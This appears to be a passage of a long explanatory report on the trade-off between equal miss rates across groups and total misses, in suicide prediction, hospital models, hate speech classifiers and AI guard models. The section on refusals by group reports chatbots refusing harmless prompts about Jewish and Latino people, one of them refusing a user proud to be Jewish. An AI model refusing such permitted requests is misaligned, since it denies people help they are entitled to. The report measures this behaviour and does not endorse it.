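Researchers have tested suicide-risk models and similar tools on millions of patient records, and how much equal miss rates worsened overall results varied widely. In a study of California emergency visits, one model missed about a sixth more suicide cases after its developers balanced the training data by race, although it raised slightly more flags. In a Kansas programme for people leaving jail, equal miss rates worsened overall results almost not at all. The harm being predicted was far rarer in California, and one group's borderline cases were much riskier than the others'.

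### The gap in outpatient mental health care

In 2021 Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, published a study of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits in seven health systems. They trained two models on half of the 1.4 million patients and tested them on the other half. Each model estimated the risk of suicide within 90 days of a visit, using diagnoses, prescriptions, previous attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire. This is how the first model, a logistic regression, performed when it flagged the riskiest tenth of visits:

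| Patients | Visits that preceded a suicide, per 10,000 | Share of those visits flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 62.2% (59.2–65.0%) |
| Black | 0.56 | 10.0% (0–23.0%) |
| Race not recorded | 5.71 | 27.5% (21.0–34.7%) |

The figure for Black patients is very uncertain because only 65 of their visits in the whole dataset preceded a suicide, and about half of those would have been in the test data. Catching three visits out of 30 would give 10.0%. The second model, a random forest, caught 6.7%, or two out of 30.

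The gaps for the other two groups in the table can arise in different ways. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives each group's AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random visit that preceded a suicide above a random visit that did not (50% for guessing). The logistic regression's AUC was 82.8% for White patients and 77.5% for Black patients, so it ranked Black patients fairly well among themselves. But their base rate was about a fifth of White patients', and few of their scores reached the common threshold. Camp's theorem predicts this pattern for calibrated scores.

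Patients with no recorded race had twice the base rate of White patients, so equally informative scores should have given them a lower miss rate. Instead, the model missed nearly three quarters of their cases, and its AUC for them was only 64.0%. A lower threshold could catch many of the Black patients whom the model missed, but it would also require reviewing lower-risk visits. It would help much less with patients whose records contain little information about their risk.

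The high miss rate for Black patients also accounts for few of the misses. If the test results held for all the visits, the model would miss about 810 visits by White patients, 230 by patients with no recorded race and 60 by Black patients. (These totals, like the others calculated from published rates in this section, are this report's own arithmetic.)

Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) lists several possible causes of this inequity. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have more trouble getting mental health care, so their records contain fewer signs of risk. When they get care, clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat a mental health condition. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents. Gregory Simon, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the team could not say which cause was responsible,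 and that the sample might have been too small.

### Tools with little or no racial gap

The models in that study predicted suicide deaths, and Kaiser Permanente was not using them on patients. Its clinics in Washington State used a model that predicted suicide attempts. Kaiser Permanente reported that a similar audit of that model found no racial or ethnic disparities. Attempts are much more common than deaths, so there are more cases to train a model on.

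Several other tools have performed about equally well across racial groups. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* covers about two million visits for mental health problems or self-harm, 899 of which preceded a suicide within 90 days. The 5% of visits the tool rated riskiest included 34.8% of these, and performance was similar across racial and ethnic groups. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a study of adolescents, the rate of suicide attempts was 0.55% for Black patients and 0.37% for White patients. The AUC was 79% for Black patients and 82% for White patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* reports comparable miss rates and false alarm rates for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids.

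A comparison by race can still overlook the people whom a tool serves worst. In *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) built models from death, hospital and insurance records in Maryland. Their measure of unequal error rates is zero when groups have equal rates. For their preferred type of model, the difference between White patients and others never exceeded 0.09. The difference reached 0.56 in some of the models between patients with and without a psychiatric diagnosis, and 0.58 between those with and without outpatient visits. The models generally predicted suicide better for people with a diagnosis. This fits Kaiser Permanente's explanation that a model has little data on someone who has had little care, which applies to people of any race.

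Small subgroup samples are a problem in this field even when the dataset is large. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, studied more than 750,000 visits at a Massachusetts health system. Some of their models missed every attempt by Black patients, but the test data included only one Black primary care patient with an attempt and twelve in specialist mental health care.

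### Testing and recalibrating models at an American Indian clinic

In Coley's study, AUC was lowest for American Indian patients, at 59.9%, but only 21 of their visits preceded a suicide. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) had more data for *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*. They worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe to test existing models on about 330,000 visits to an Indian Health Service unit in the American Southwest. About 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native.

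One model came from the Mental Health Research Network, which also supported Coley's study, and the other from Vanderbilt University. The network's model had an AUC of 81% for suicide attempts within 90 days, compared with 68% for Vanderbilt's. The tenth of visits that the network's model rated riskiest included 51.2% of the visits that preceded an attempt, compared with 19.6% for Vanderbilt's. A clinic that chose Vanderbilt's model would therefore have missed many more people, whatever it did about thresholds.

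Haroz and colleagues suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because it relied more on counts of billing and administrative codes, which depend on how each health system records its work. The network's model used fewer predictors, which its developers had chosen from known risk factors.

Both models were badly calibrated for these patients. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with the rates of harm observed at each level without reversing the order of any two cases. Both models then passed the calibration test. Because the order doesn't change, recalibration alone can't help a clinic that always reviews the riskiest tenth of its own visits. It can help when several clinics share a threshold or a team of reviewers. If one clinic's scores are too low, its patients will lose reviews to lower-risk patients elsewhere, and correcting the scores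 can reduce both the gap in miss rates and the total number of misses.

The clinic's existing screening, which combined questionnaires with known suicidal thoughts and past attempts, caught 36.7% of the visits that preceded an attempt. Staff would have had to evaluate 39 visits for each one caught. At the same miss rate, the network's model would have required 50 evaluations per case caught, and Vanderbilt's 172. The network's model was no more efficient than screening at that miss rate, but it could catch more cases. Catching half of them would have required 61 evaluations per case caught.

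A model that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. When Josselyn and colleagues applied the network's published models in Massachusetts, the AUC was only 67% in primary care and 65% in mental health care. Models retrained on local data reached 76% and 92%. However, the researchers split the data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the retrained models' results.

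### Emergency visits in California

None of these studies compared total misses before and after an attempt to equalize miss rates. *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths* (Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor, 2022) reports enough detail to make that comparison. The study used records of 35 million visits, for any medical reason, to California emergency departments from 2009 to 2012, along with death records up to 2013. The task was to predict from a single visit whether the patient would die by suicide during the study period.

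Fewer than 0.11% of the records belonged to someone who did. A model trained on the raw data could be more than 99.8% accurate by predicting that nobody would die by suicide, so the researchers built smaller training sets with equal numbers of suicide and non-suicide records. They did this in three ways:

- **Blind:** They sampled the records without regard to race.
- **Separate:** They trained a different model for each racial group.
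- **Equity:** They drew 7,500 suicide records and 7,500 other records from each of four groups (White, Hispanic, Black and Asian patients) and trained one model on all of them.

They tried each approach with four types of model, and chose thresholds that left about 76% of harmless training records unflagged. They imagined that a flagged patient might receive a phone call after leaving hospital. The logistic regressions gave these results on new patients, with the share of suicide records caught first and the false alarm rate second:

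| Training | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 76% / 43% | 32% / 6% | 30% / 7% | 43% / 9% |
| Separate | 58% / 25% | 63% / 26% | 56% / 34% | 69% / 34% |
| Equity | 61% / 29% | 63% / 24% | 52% / 22% | 58% / 21% |

Equity training cut the average gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 47 percentage points to 14. Hispanic patients' miss rate fell from 68% to 37%, while White patients' rose from 24% to 39%.

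Reeves and colleagues did not add up the misses, but their data include the number of suicide records in each group: 27,974 for White patients, 4,739 for Hispanic patients, 2,099 for Black patients and 1,246 for Asian patients, or 36,058 in all. Applying the published error rates to the full dataset gives the following estimates for blind and equity training:

| Type of model | Range in share caught | Missed suicide records | Change in false alarms |
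|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 to 14 points | 12,100 to 14,200 | +3% |
| Naive Bayes | 37 to 12 points | 13,400 to 14,700 | +8% |
| XGBoost | 56 to 24 points | 10,900 to 11,500 | +15% |
| Random forest | 58 to 13 points | 11,900 to 10,900 | +37% |

These are counts of records, not people. The 9,364 patients who died by suicide had about four records each, so a model that missed someone at one visit might have caught them at another.

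The logistic regression comes closest to a test with fixed review capacity, because the number of flags barely changed. It caught about 2,100 more records from Hispanic, Black and Asian patients but missed 4,200 more from White patients. Missed records rose by 17% and false alarms rose slightly, so total harm increased however one weighs misses against false alarms, provided that each type of error is equally harmful in every group.

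The exchange argument explains why. Equity training removed about 2.4 million false alarms among White patients and lost one correct flag for every 580 false alarms removed. It added about 2.7 million false alarms among the other groups and gained one correct flag for every 1,270 added. The flags removed for White patients were therefore more than twice as likely to be correct as the flags added for the other groups.

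The sampling itself produced this shift. Like the reweighting described earlier, it had the effect of a hidden threshold change, in this case making the threshold stricter for White patients. In the original data, the number of records per 100,000 that belonged to someone who died by suicide was 161 for White patients, 62 for Asian patients, 48 for Hispanic patients and 47 for Black patients. The equity training set had the same proportion of suicide records for every group, so a model trained on it could not learn this difference. If the model's scores fit that training set, a White patient would have about 3.4 times the odds of suicide of a Hispanic patient with the same score.

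Equity training also changed the models themselves, so the results don't isolate the effect of moving thresholds. But it did not improve the ranking within groups. The logistic regression's AUC fell from 77% to 76% for Asian patients, from 73% to 71% for Black patients and from 73% to 72% for White patients, and stayed at 77% for Hispanic patients. The other models' AUCs changed by similarly small amounts. Most of the change in miss rates therefore came from raising or lowering whole groups' scores relative to the threshold.

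With all four types of model, training a separate model for each group led to more missed records than either of the other approaches, between 14,800 and 15,700. Each model could learn its own group's signs of risk but could not learn from the other groups' records, and the separate thresholds again removed many flags from White patients.

### More flags and fewer misses

The random forest seems to be an exception, because equity training reduced both its gap between groups and its total misses. But it also produced 3.3 million more false alarms, or about 3,300 for each additional record caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. If each flag leads to a phone call, the burden of a false alarm is small compared with a death. But if catching a record prevented a death one time in a hundred, each death prevented would take about 330,000 extra calls.

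The blind XGBoost model missed almost the same number of records as the equity random forest and raised 3.5 million fewer false alarms. A hospital that cared only about total harm could have got the lower number of misses by choosing a different type of model. But the gap between Black and White patients would have been much larger, since XGBoost caught 81% of White patients' suicide records and only 27% of Black patients'.

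The drop of 1,000 misses is also uncertain. Over ten runs, the share of White patients' suicide records that the equity random forest caught had a standard deviation of six percentage points, or about 1,700 records. The rise of 2,100 misses for logistic regression is more certain because its results for White patients varied by only about two points.

Label bias could change the comparison. Reeves and colleagues warn that officials may misclassify suicides more often in some racial groups than in others. Suppose officials recorded every suicide by a White patient but only half of those in the other groups, and the model caught recorded and unrecorded suicides at the same rates. The 2,100 extra catches would then be 4,200, enough to offset the loss among White patients. A smaller error in the records would reduce the apparent net loss from parity without eliminating it.

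### Penalties in hospital prediction models

Changing the training data left the ranking within each group nearly intact, but adding a fairness penalty during training often damages it. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested penalties on three collections of records: 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston and about eight million people in an American insurance database. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. They compared groups by race, sex or age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and type of group.

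For each combination they tried six penalties, each at ten strengths. Two penalties pushed the scores of patients who had the outcome to be similar across groups, which corresponds to miss-rate parity. Two others did this both for patients with the outcome and for patients without it, and the last two aimed to make scores similar across groups overall. With few exceptions, strengthening any of the first four penalties made predictions steadily worse for every group, including the group the penalty was supposed to help. Calibration generally worsened too.

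Penalties did not always narrow the gap. When the researchers tried to equalize the scores of men and women whom Stanford later readmitted, the strongest penalty raised the measured difference from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

The clearest improvement came from a penalty that made the groups' scores similar overall, regardless of outcomes. Without any penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an AUC of 66% for Black patients and 71% for White patients. The penalty raised the AUC for Black patients to 69%. The original model may have learned little about Black patients, who made up only 4% of the Stanford data, and the penalty may have happened to push it toward a better solution. The other tests did not consistently show this improvement.

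These results probably overstate what an operator would lose by equalizing miss rates at one threshold. The researchers used penalties to equalize either the average score or the whole distribution of scores, and matching the whole distribution would equalize miss rates at every threshold. They also note that imposing parity as a constraint might lose less than adding a penalty.

Pfohl and colleagues argue that none of these measures can show whether a tool improves anyone's health, which depends on the treatment that follows a flag and on why the groups' outcomes differ. They advise developers to work with patients' representatives on these questions and to accept that the answer may be not to use a prediction model.

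### Adding race to a model of hospital admissions

Developers can also change the gap by deciding whether a model may use race. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two versions of a neural network on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Both predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient, using information such as age, vital signs and the main complaint. Only one version knew the patient's race. Adding race had these effects in 112,864 test visits:

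| Patients | Share of admissions caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 64.7% to 65.4% | 17% to 18% |
| Black | 53.5% to 43.2% | 11% to 7% |
| Hispanic | 48.9% to 38.9% | 10% to 6% |
| All patients | 61.3% to 59.2% | 14% to 13% |

Overall accuracy was 76.75% for both versions of the model. Adding race produced about 880 more misses and 880 fewer false alarms, which cancelled out because accuracy counts both errors equally. A hospital that compared only accuracy would not have known that the version with race missed 735 more admissions of Black patients and 234 more of Hispanic patients.

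Giving the model patients' race lowered its estimates for Black and Hispanic patients, as one would expect from their lower admission rates. The hospital admitted 43% of White patients in the data, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients.

Leaving race out therefore narrowed the gap and reduced total misses, but it also produced about 1,800 more flags. Both versions had an AUC of about 84%, so lowering the threshold of the version with race would probably catch most of the extra cases it missed, though not with the same distribution between groups.

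A deeper problem is that the models predicted whether the hospital admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed admission. If doctors admitted Black patients less readily than equally ill White patients, a model given race could learn to repeat the pattern, and its lower estimates would count as correct. Licoppe and colleagues recommend that developers leave race out of such models unless they have first checked its effects. But in the British diabetes study described earlier, where the model predicted a disease, leaving out ethnicity made it underestimate the risk for Asian and Black people. Whether a model should use race therefore depends partly on whether the recorded differences between groups reflect illness or how doctors treated each group.

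### Mental health outreach in Kansas

The strongest evidence that parity can be achieved with little loss of performance comes from Rodolfa and colleagues. Equalizing miss rates in their four programmes caused almost no loss of precision. Because the programmes' lists had a fixed length, the number of misses barely changed either.

In the Kansas programme for people at risk of returning to jail, the chosen models originally reached a share of White people in need that was 40–100% higher than the share of Black people in need. Setting separate thresholds for each group brought the ratio close to one in later data. The researchers repeated the Kansas analysis with shorter and longer lists, and precision stayed about the same at every length they tried.

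The Kansas tool's flags were right far more often than the California tool's. About 12% of the Kansas population returned to jail within a year, and the models were more than four times as good as random selection, so about half of the 500 people on the list were truly at risk. Many people just below the threshold would have been at similar risk. In California, the blind logistic regression flagged a quarter of all records, and only about one flag in 360 was right. Moving a flag from a White patient to someone in another group usually meant flagging someone at much lower risk.

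Rodolfa and colleagues expected that a more elaborate method might do better than adjusting thresholds. They picked the best model for each racial group separately, then combined the results into one list. This method was no more precise, and it was less reliable at equalizing miss rates for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas population. With so few cases, the model that looked best for them had often done well on the earlier data by chance. Because it looked precise, the method gave Hispanic people only a few places on the list, which were too few to reach parity when the model did worse on new data. When the researchers resampled the data to make the Hispanic share more than 20%, the method became competitive with ordinary group thresholds.

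## Evidence from content moderation

Researchers studying unequal errors in content moderation began with false alarms and for years measured little else. The best-known studies show that hate speech classifiers flag tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, but they don't report how much real abuse the classifiers miss in either dialect. Newer tests of language models count misses by group. Very few publications include the data needed to compare total misses before and after someone narrowed the gap between groups. In those that do, better training reduced both the gap and the total, while shifting errors from one group to another slightly raised the total.

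### Tweets in African American English

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of tweets that annotators had labeled toxic or harmless. Annotators had labeled tweets with features of African American English toxic more often, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or if its author identified as African American. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, which suggests that some of the original labels were wrong.

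*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that the false alarm rate for African American English reached 46% in Sap's tests. In the paper, training a classifier to retain less information about dialect reduced false alarms on tweets in African American English by 2.2–3.2%. The paper's only measure of racial bias was the false alarm rate.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained one classifier on each of five datasets and ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white American neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. Another labelled 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. The only significant difference in the other direction was for racism, where one classifier labelled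 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones as racist.

The study measured only how often each group's tweets were flagged. It could not measure false alarms or misses, because nobody had labelled the tweets as harmful or harmless. Davidson and colleagues argued that real differences in behaviour were unlikely to explain the differences in flagging, because they expected white users to post more racist abuse than Black users. When they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, most of the differences shrank but did not disappear.

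The same classifiers missed much of the abuse in held-out tweets from their own collections. One caught 53% of hate speech and another caught 19% of harassment. Davidson and colleagues did not break these figures down by dialect.

Biased labels can hide misses as well as create false alarms. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, which Sabadin and colleagues also describe, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to silence Black users and leave up abuse aimed at them, and a test based on the same labels would count both errors as correct.

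### When 97% of the tweets have a harmful label

One of the five collections, which Davidson had built with other colleagues in 2017, became a standard test for methods of reducing dialect bias. Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, combined its "hate" and "offensive" labels into one harmful class and used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Share harmful |
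|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 8,725 | 302 | 97% |
| Other tweets | 11,895 | 3,861 | 75% |

These shares are weak evidence of how people talk, because the 2017 team collected tweets by searching for words from a list of hate speech terms. Some words are slurs when one person uses them and friendly when another does. Davidson and colleagues found one such word in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. A search for such words will collect many ordinary conversations between Black users, and annotators who misread the dialect will then mark them as offensive.

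Accuracy is almost meaningless here because so few of the tweets are harmless. A program that flagged every tweet in African American English would be right 97% of the time and miss no harmful tweets, which is better than any classifier Kovatchev and colleagues tested.

The false alarm rate is also unreliable, because only about 60 of the 302 tweets it depends on were in the test set, so a single tweet changes the rate by about 1.7 percentage points.

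The measured false alarm rate of 12% could also be far too low. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,725 tweets labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the classifier flags them as often as the others with that label, about 88% of the time. Each of those flags counts as a success when it is really a false alarm. With correct labels, the classifier would have about 920 false alarms among 1,302 harmless tweets, a rate of 71%. Mislabelled tweets also distort the miss rate, and nobody knows how many there are.

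### Equalizing accuracy between dialects

Kovatchev and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on this collection, first for overall accuracy and then for equal accuracy in the two dialects. They did not try to equalize miss rates, and they reported false alarms but not misses. The missing figures follow from the others, because every error that is not a false alarm is a miss. These are the results for the best classifier, which used the language model BERT (African American English comes first):

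| | Trained for overall accuracy | Trained for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.1% / 94.3% | 91.5% / 91.5% |
| False alarm rate | 12.4% / 5.3% | 8.1% / 7.9% |
| Miss rate (calculated) | 11.9% / 5.9% | 8.6% / 8.6% |

The false alarm rates are for the training data. On test tweets they moved from 13.3% and 4.6% to 8.8% and 7.3%.

Overall accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. When the counts are scaled to the whole collection, misses rose by about 2%, from roughly 1,730 to 1,780, and false alarms rose by more than a third, from about 240 to 330. If the labels are right and an error does equal harm in either dialect, total harm increased a little.

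As the gap narrowed, the share of tweets flagged rose from about 86% to 89% for people who write in African American English and fell slightly for everyone else. Among the tweets in African American English, the classifier stopped flagging about 13 that were labeled harmless and started flagging about 290 that were labeled harmful. Kovatchev and colleagues wanted to reduce the suppression of already marginalized voices. If many of the harmful labels are mistaken, their method may have increased that suppression.

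The loss from equalizing accuracy also depended on the quality of the classifier. In a smaller neural network, overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.4%. The gap between groups narrowed mainly because accuracy on other tweets fell by almost five points, while accuracy on African American English rose by less than one. The network made about nine new errors on other tweets for each error it avoided on African American English, compared with 1.4 for BERT.

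BERT's results also illustrate how little overall accuracy can fall when the first part of a gap is closed. Reducing the accuracy gap from 6.1 points to 1.8 lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points, and closing the remaining 1.8 points lowered it by about another 0.3.

Equal accuracy does not generally produce equal error rates. Accuracy in a group is

1 − [base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

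If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their accuracies will differ unless the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. BERT came close to this exception, with miss and false alarm rates near 8% for both groups. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease proved that equal error rates and equal accuracy conflict under realistic conditions. They recommend equal accuracy for detecting which group a post is about, because they consider both kinds of error equally bad in that task. They note that in toxicity detection, a gap in misses may itself be unjust to the people moderation is supposed to protect.

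### The same sentence about different groups

Platforms and researchers now often ask a general language model whether a post is hateful. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four such models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. They filled in each of 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group's name changed, so differences in base rates or wording could not explain a gap between groups.

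All four models looked excellent overall, with balanced accuracy between 95% and 97%. But two of them missed noticeably more hate against women. The table shows how far each model's miss rate for women exceeded its average for the other six groups:

| Model | Excess miss rate for women (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) |
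| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women. At its average rate for the other groups, it would have missed about five. For example, it missed "I really can't stand women like you" but labeled the same sentence about trans people hateful. In 22 of 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but caught another group's version, its explanations described the statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, and cited protected status for the other group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but it shows the standard a human reviewer would see.

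These misses should be easier to recover than those in suicide prediction, where some patients' records contain few signs of risk. Hy4 already flags the same abuse when it is about someone else, so catching these cases does not require loosening the standard for anyone. But changing the threshold probably wouldn't be enough, because the models' confidence was about as high in their mistakes about women as in their other mistakes.

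Wang and Song tried to make the instruction clearer by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An operator tracking only the gap for women would have seen a small improvement.

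The study also measures false alarms, and the gaps between groups there mostly had a different cause. GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess fell to 3.6 points when Wang and Song compared identical templates. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people were sentences in which group members used slurs for themselves, and HateCheck contains such sentences for only some groups. Sabadin and colleagues report that four systems tested in 2021 also struggled with reclaimed slurs, correctly passing only 18–40% of HateCheck's harmless uses, although they handled other harmless profanity almost perfectly.

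All the sentences are short, artificial and in English, and Chinese companies developed all four models. The gaps might be larger or smaller for real posts.

### Refusals by group

A chatbot can also make both kinds of error when it decides whether to answer. Refusing a harmless request resembles a false alarm, and complying with a hateful one resembles a miss. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both errors in openly available models, using prompts about 13 demographic groups.

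They conclude that models protect prominent racial and religious groups well but are weaker against attacks on disabled people. The evidence for the weakness on disability is thin and comes mainly from Airavata, an Indian model that produced harmful text for 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 2.6–5.7% for the other groups. Mental disability was not clearly the worst category for any other model, and DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate there, at 0.05%.

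Most models had rates below 1% for every group, and the measurement is too rough to compare groups reliably at that level. Two other language models judged the responses and often disagreed about which were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other, so a gap of 0.1 points between two groups could easily be due to the choice of judge.

The judges agreed much more about refusals, so the findings on false alarms are more reliable. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% overall. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

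Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones. On one set of borderline prompts, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless ones and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%. Switching from Airavata to Qwen-2.5-7B would reduce both kinds of error, which changing a threshold cannot do.

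### Guard models in different languages

Guard models are classifiers that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tests several on 100 simple harmful prompts in each of six languages: English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi. The published scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harm caught. Since every prompt is harmful, precision is 100%, and the share caught is F1 / (2 − F1). That gives these results, with each model's size in billions of parameters:

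| Guard model | Caught in English | Caught in Bengali | Gap, best to worst language | Missed out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98 | 61 | 37 points | 98 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 98 | 91 | 8 points | 44 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 52 | 35 | 17 points | 333 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 83 | 74 | 13 points | 117 |

The small ShieldGemma had less than half the gap of the small Llama Guard but more than three times as many misses. Its gap was smaller mainly because it also did badly in English. In both families, the larger model had a smaller gap and fewer misses than the small one.

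The same paper makes a before-and-after comparison possible. Its researchers trained a guard model in three ways: by ordinary fine-tuning on examples, by reinforcement learning, and by their own method. The numbers caught out of 100 were:

| Training | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hindi | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94 | 95 | 92 | 87 | 53 | 67 | 112 |
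| Reinforcement learning | 99 | 93 | 90 | 91 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| Their own method | 94 | 92 | 86 | 86 | 81 | 81 | 80 |

Replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning cut the gap from 42 points to 23 and prevented 38 misses, most of them in Bengali, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to recognize harm that it previously could not. Switching from reinforcement learning to the researchers' own method cut the gap to 13 points but added six misses. The classifier caught nine more harmful prompts in Bengali and Hindi combined, but fifteen fewer in the other four languages. A difference of six misses out of 600 may be due to chance. Because the test contains no harmless prompts, it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms any of these models would raise.

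Miss rates can be similar across groups because a classifier misses nearly everything in every group. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. Its miss rates were therefore at least 94% in all eight languages and differed by no more than six points.

A classifier that flags almost nothing in a language will have almost no false alarms there. Sabadin and colleagues warn that when evaluators report only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can therefore appear to be the most fairly treated. In their tests, the language in which one system most often flagged harmless statements was also the one in which it most often missed hateful ones.

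Some developers and evaluators now consider both misses and false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the two rates separately in its multilingual results. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 guard models, highlights a low false alarm rate only if the model also catches at least half of the harmful cases.

Tests of whole chatbots have found smaller differences between languages than those in the worst guard models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than those in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and strongest against intellectual property violations.

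Researchers have studied dialects of English much less. No published audit of Llama Guard or a similar model seems to report miss rates for African American English, even though the dialect prompted much of this research.

### Correcting a model's answers as it runs

Many companies use language models they can't retrain, so some researchers try to narrow gaps between groups while the model produces its answer. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) have a model reason about each case 32 times. A second, smaller model checks each line of reasoning for signs of prejudice and gives fairer reasoning a higher score. The final answer is a vote in which reasoning with a higher score counts for more. With their usual setting, reasoning that scores 0.93 has about three times the weight of reasoning that scores 0.70.

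Hall and colleagues tested the weighted vote on online comments that mention Christians or Muslims. The original gap in error rates, which covers both misses and false alarms, was more than 60 points. An ordinary majority vote did not reduce it. The weighted vote reduced it by more than ten points and raised accuracy by about four, so the model made fewer errors in total. They also measured the gap in misses, but they don't give the number of misses before and after, so misses could have risen if false alarms fell by more. They started with a small model that had a very large gap, which probably left more room for improvement than a stronger system would.

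FairToT, the system in *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), substitutes different groups into a hateful sentence and has the model score each version. If the scores vary too much, it tells the model to score the versions again so that they differ by no more than 0.02. The variation between groups then falls by more than 99% in many of the paper's tests.

That figure mostly confirms that the model followed instructions. The prompt includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn so that they won't be identical. Those offsets have a variance of 0.000067, and the variance remaining after the correction was usually between 0.000065 and 0.000075.

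Every sentence in the evaluation was hateful, but Ren and colleagues report neither misses nor accuracy. In their example, the model first gave three versions of a sentence scores of 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. After the correction, the scores were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. With a threshold of 0.70, a platform would now catch the one version it had missed. With a threshold of 0.75, it would go from catching two of the three to missing all three.

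## What equal miss rates are meant to achieve

When reviews are scarce, an operator who equalizes miss rates usually misses more people in danger overall. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether equality justifies the extra misses, because they disagree about what equality protects.

Most people in this debate accept that like cases should be treated alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, this principle can support either a common threshold or equal miss rates, because cases can be alike in different respects. A common threshold treats people the same if they look equally risky on the evidence, while equal miss rates give people who really are in danger the same chance of detection whichever group they belong to. Some people would instead give priority to the worst-served group,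 or ask how much an error hurts the person who suffers it.

### Equal treatment for equal risk

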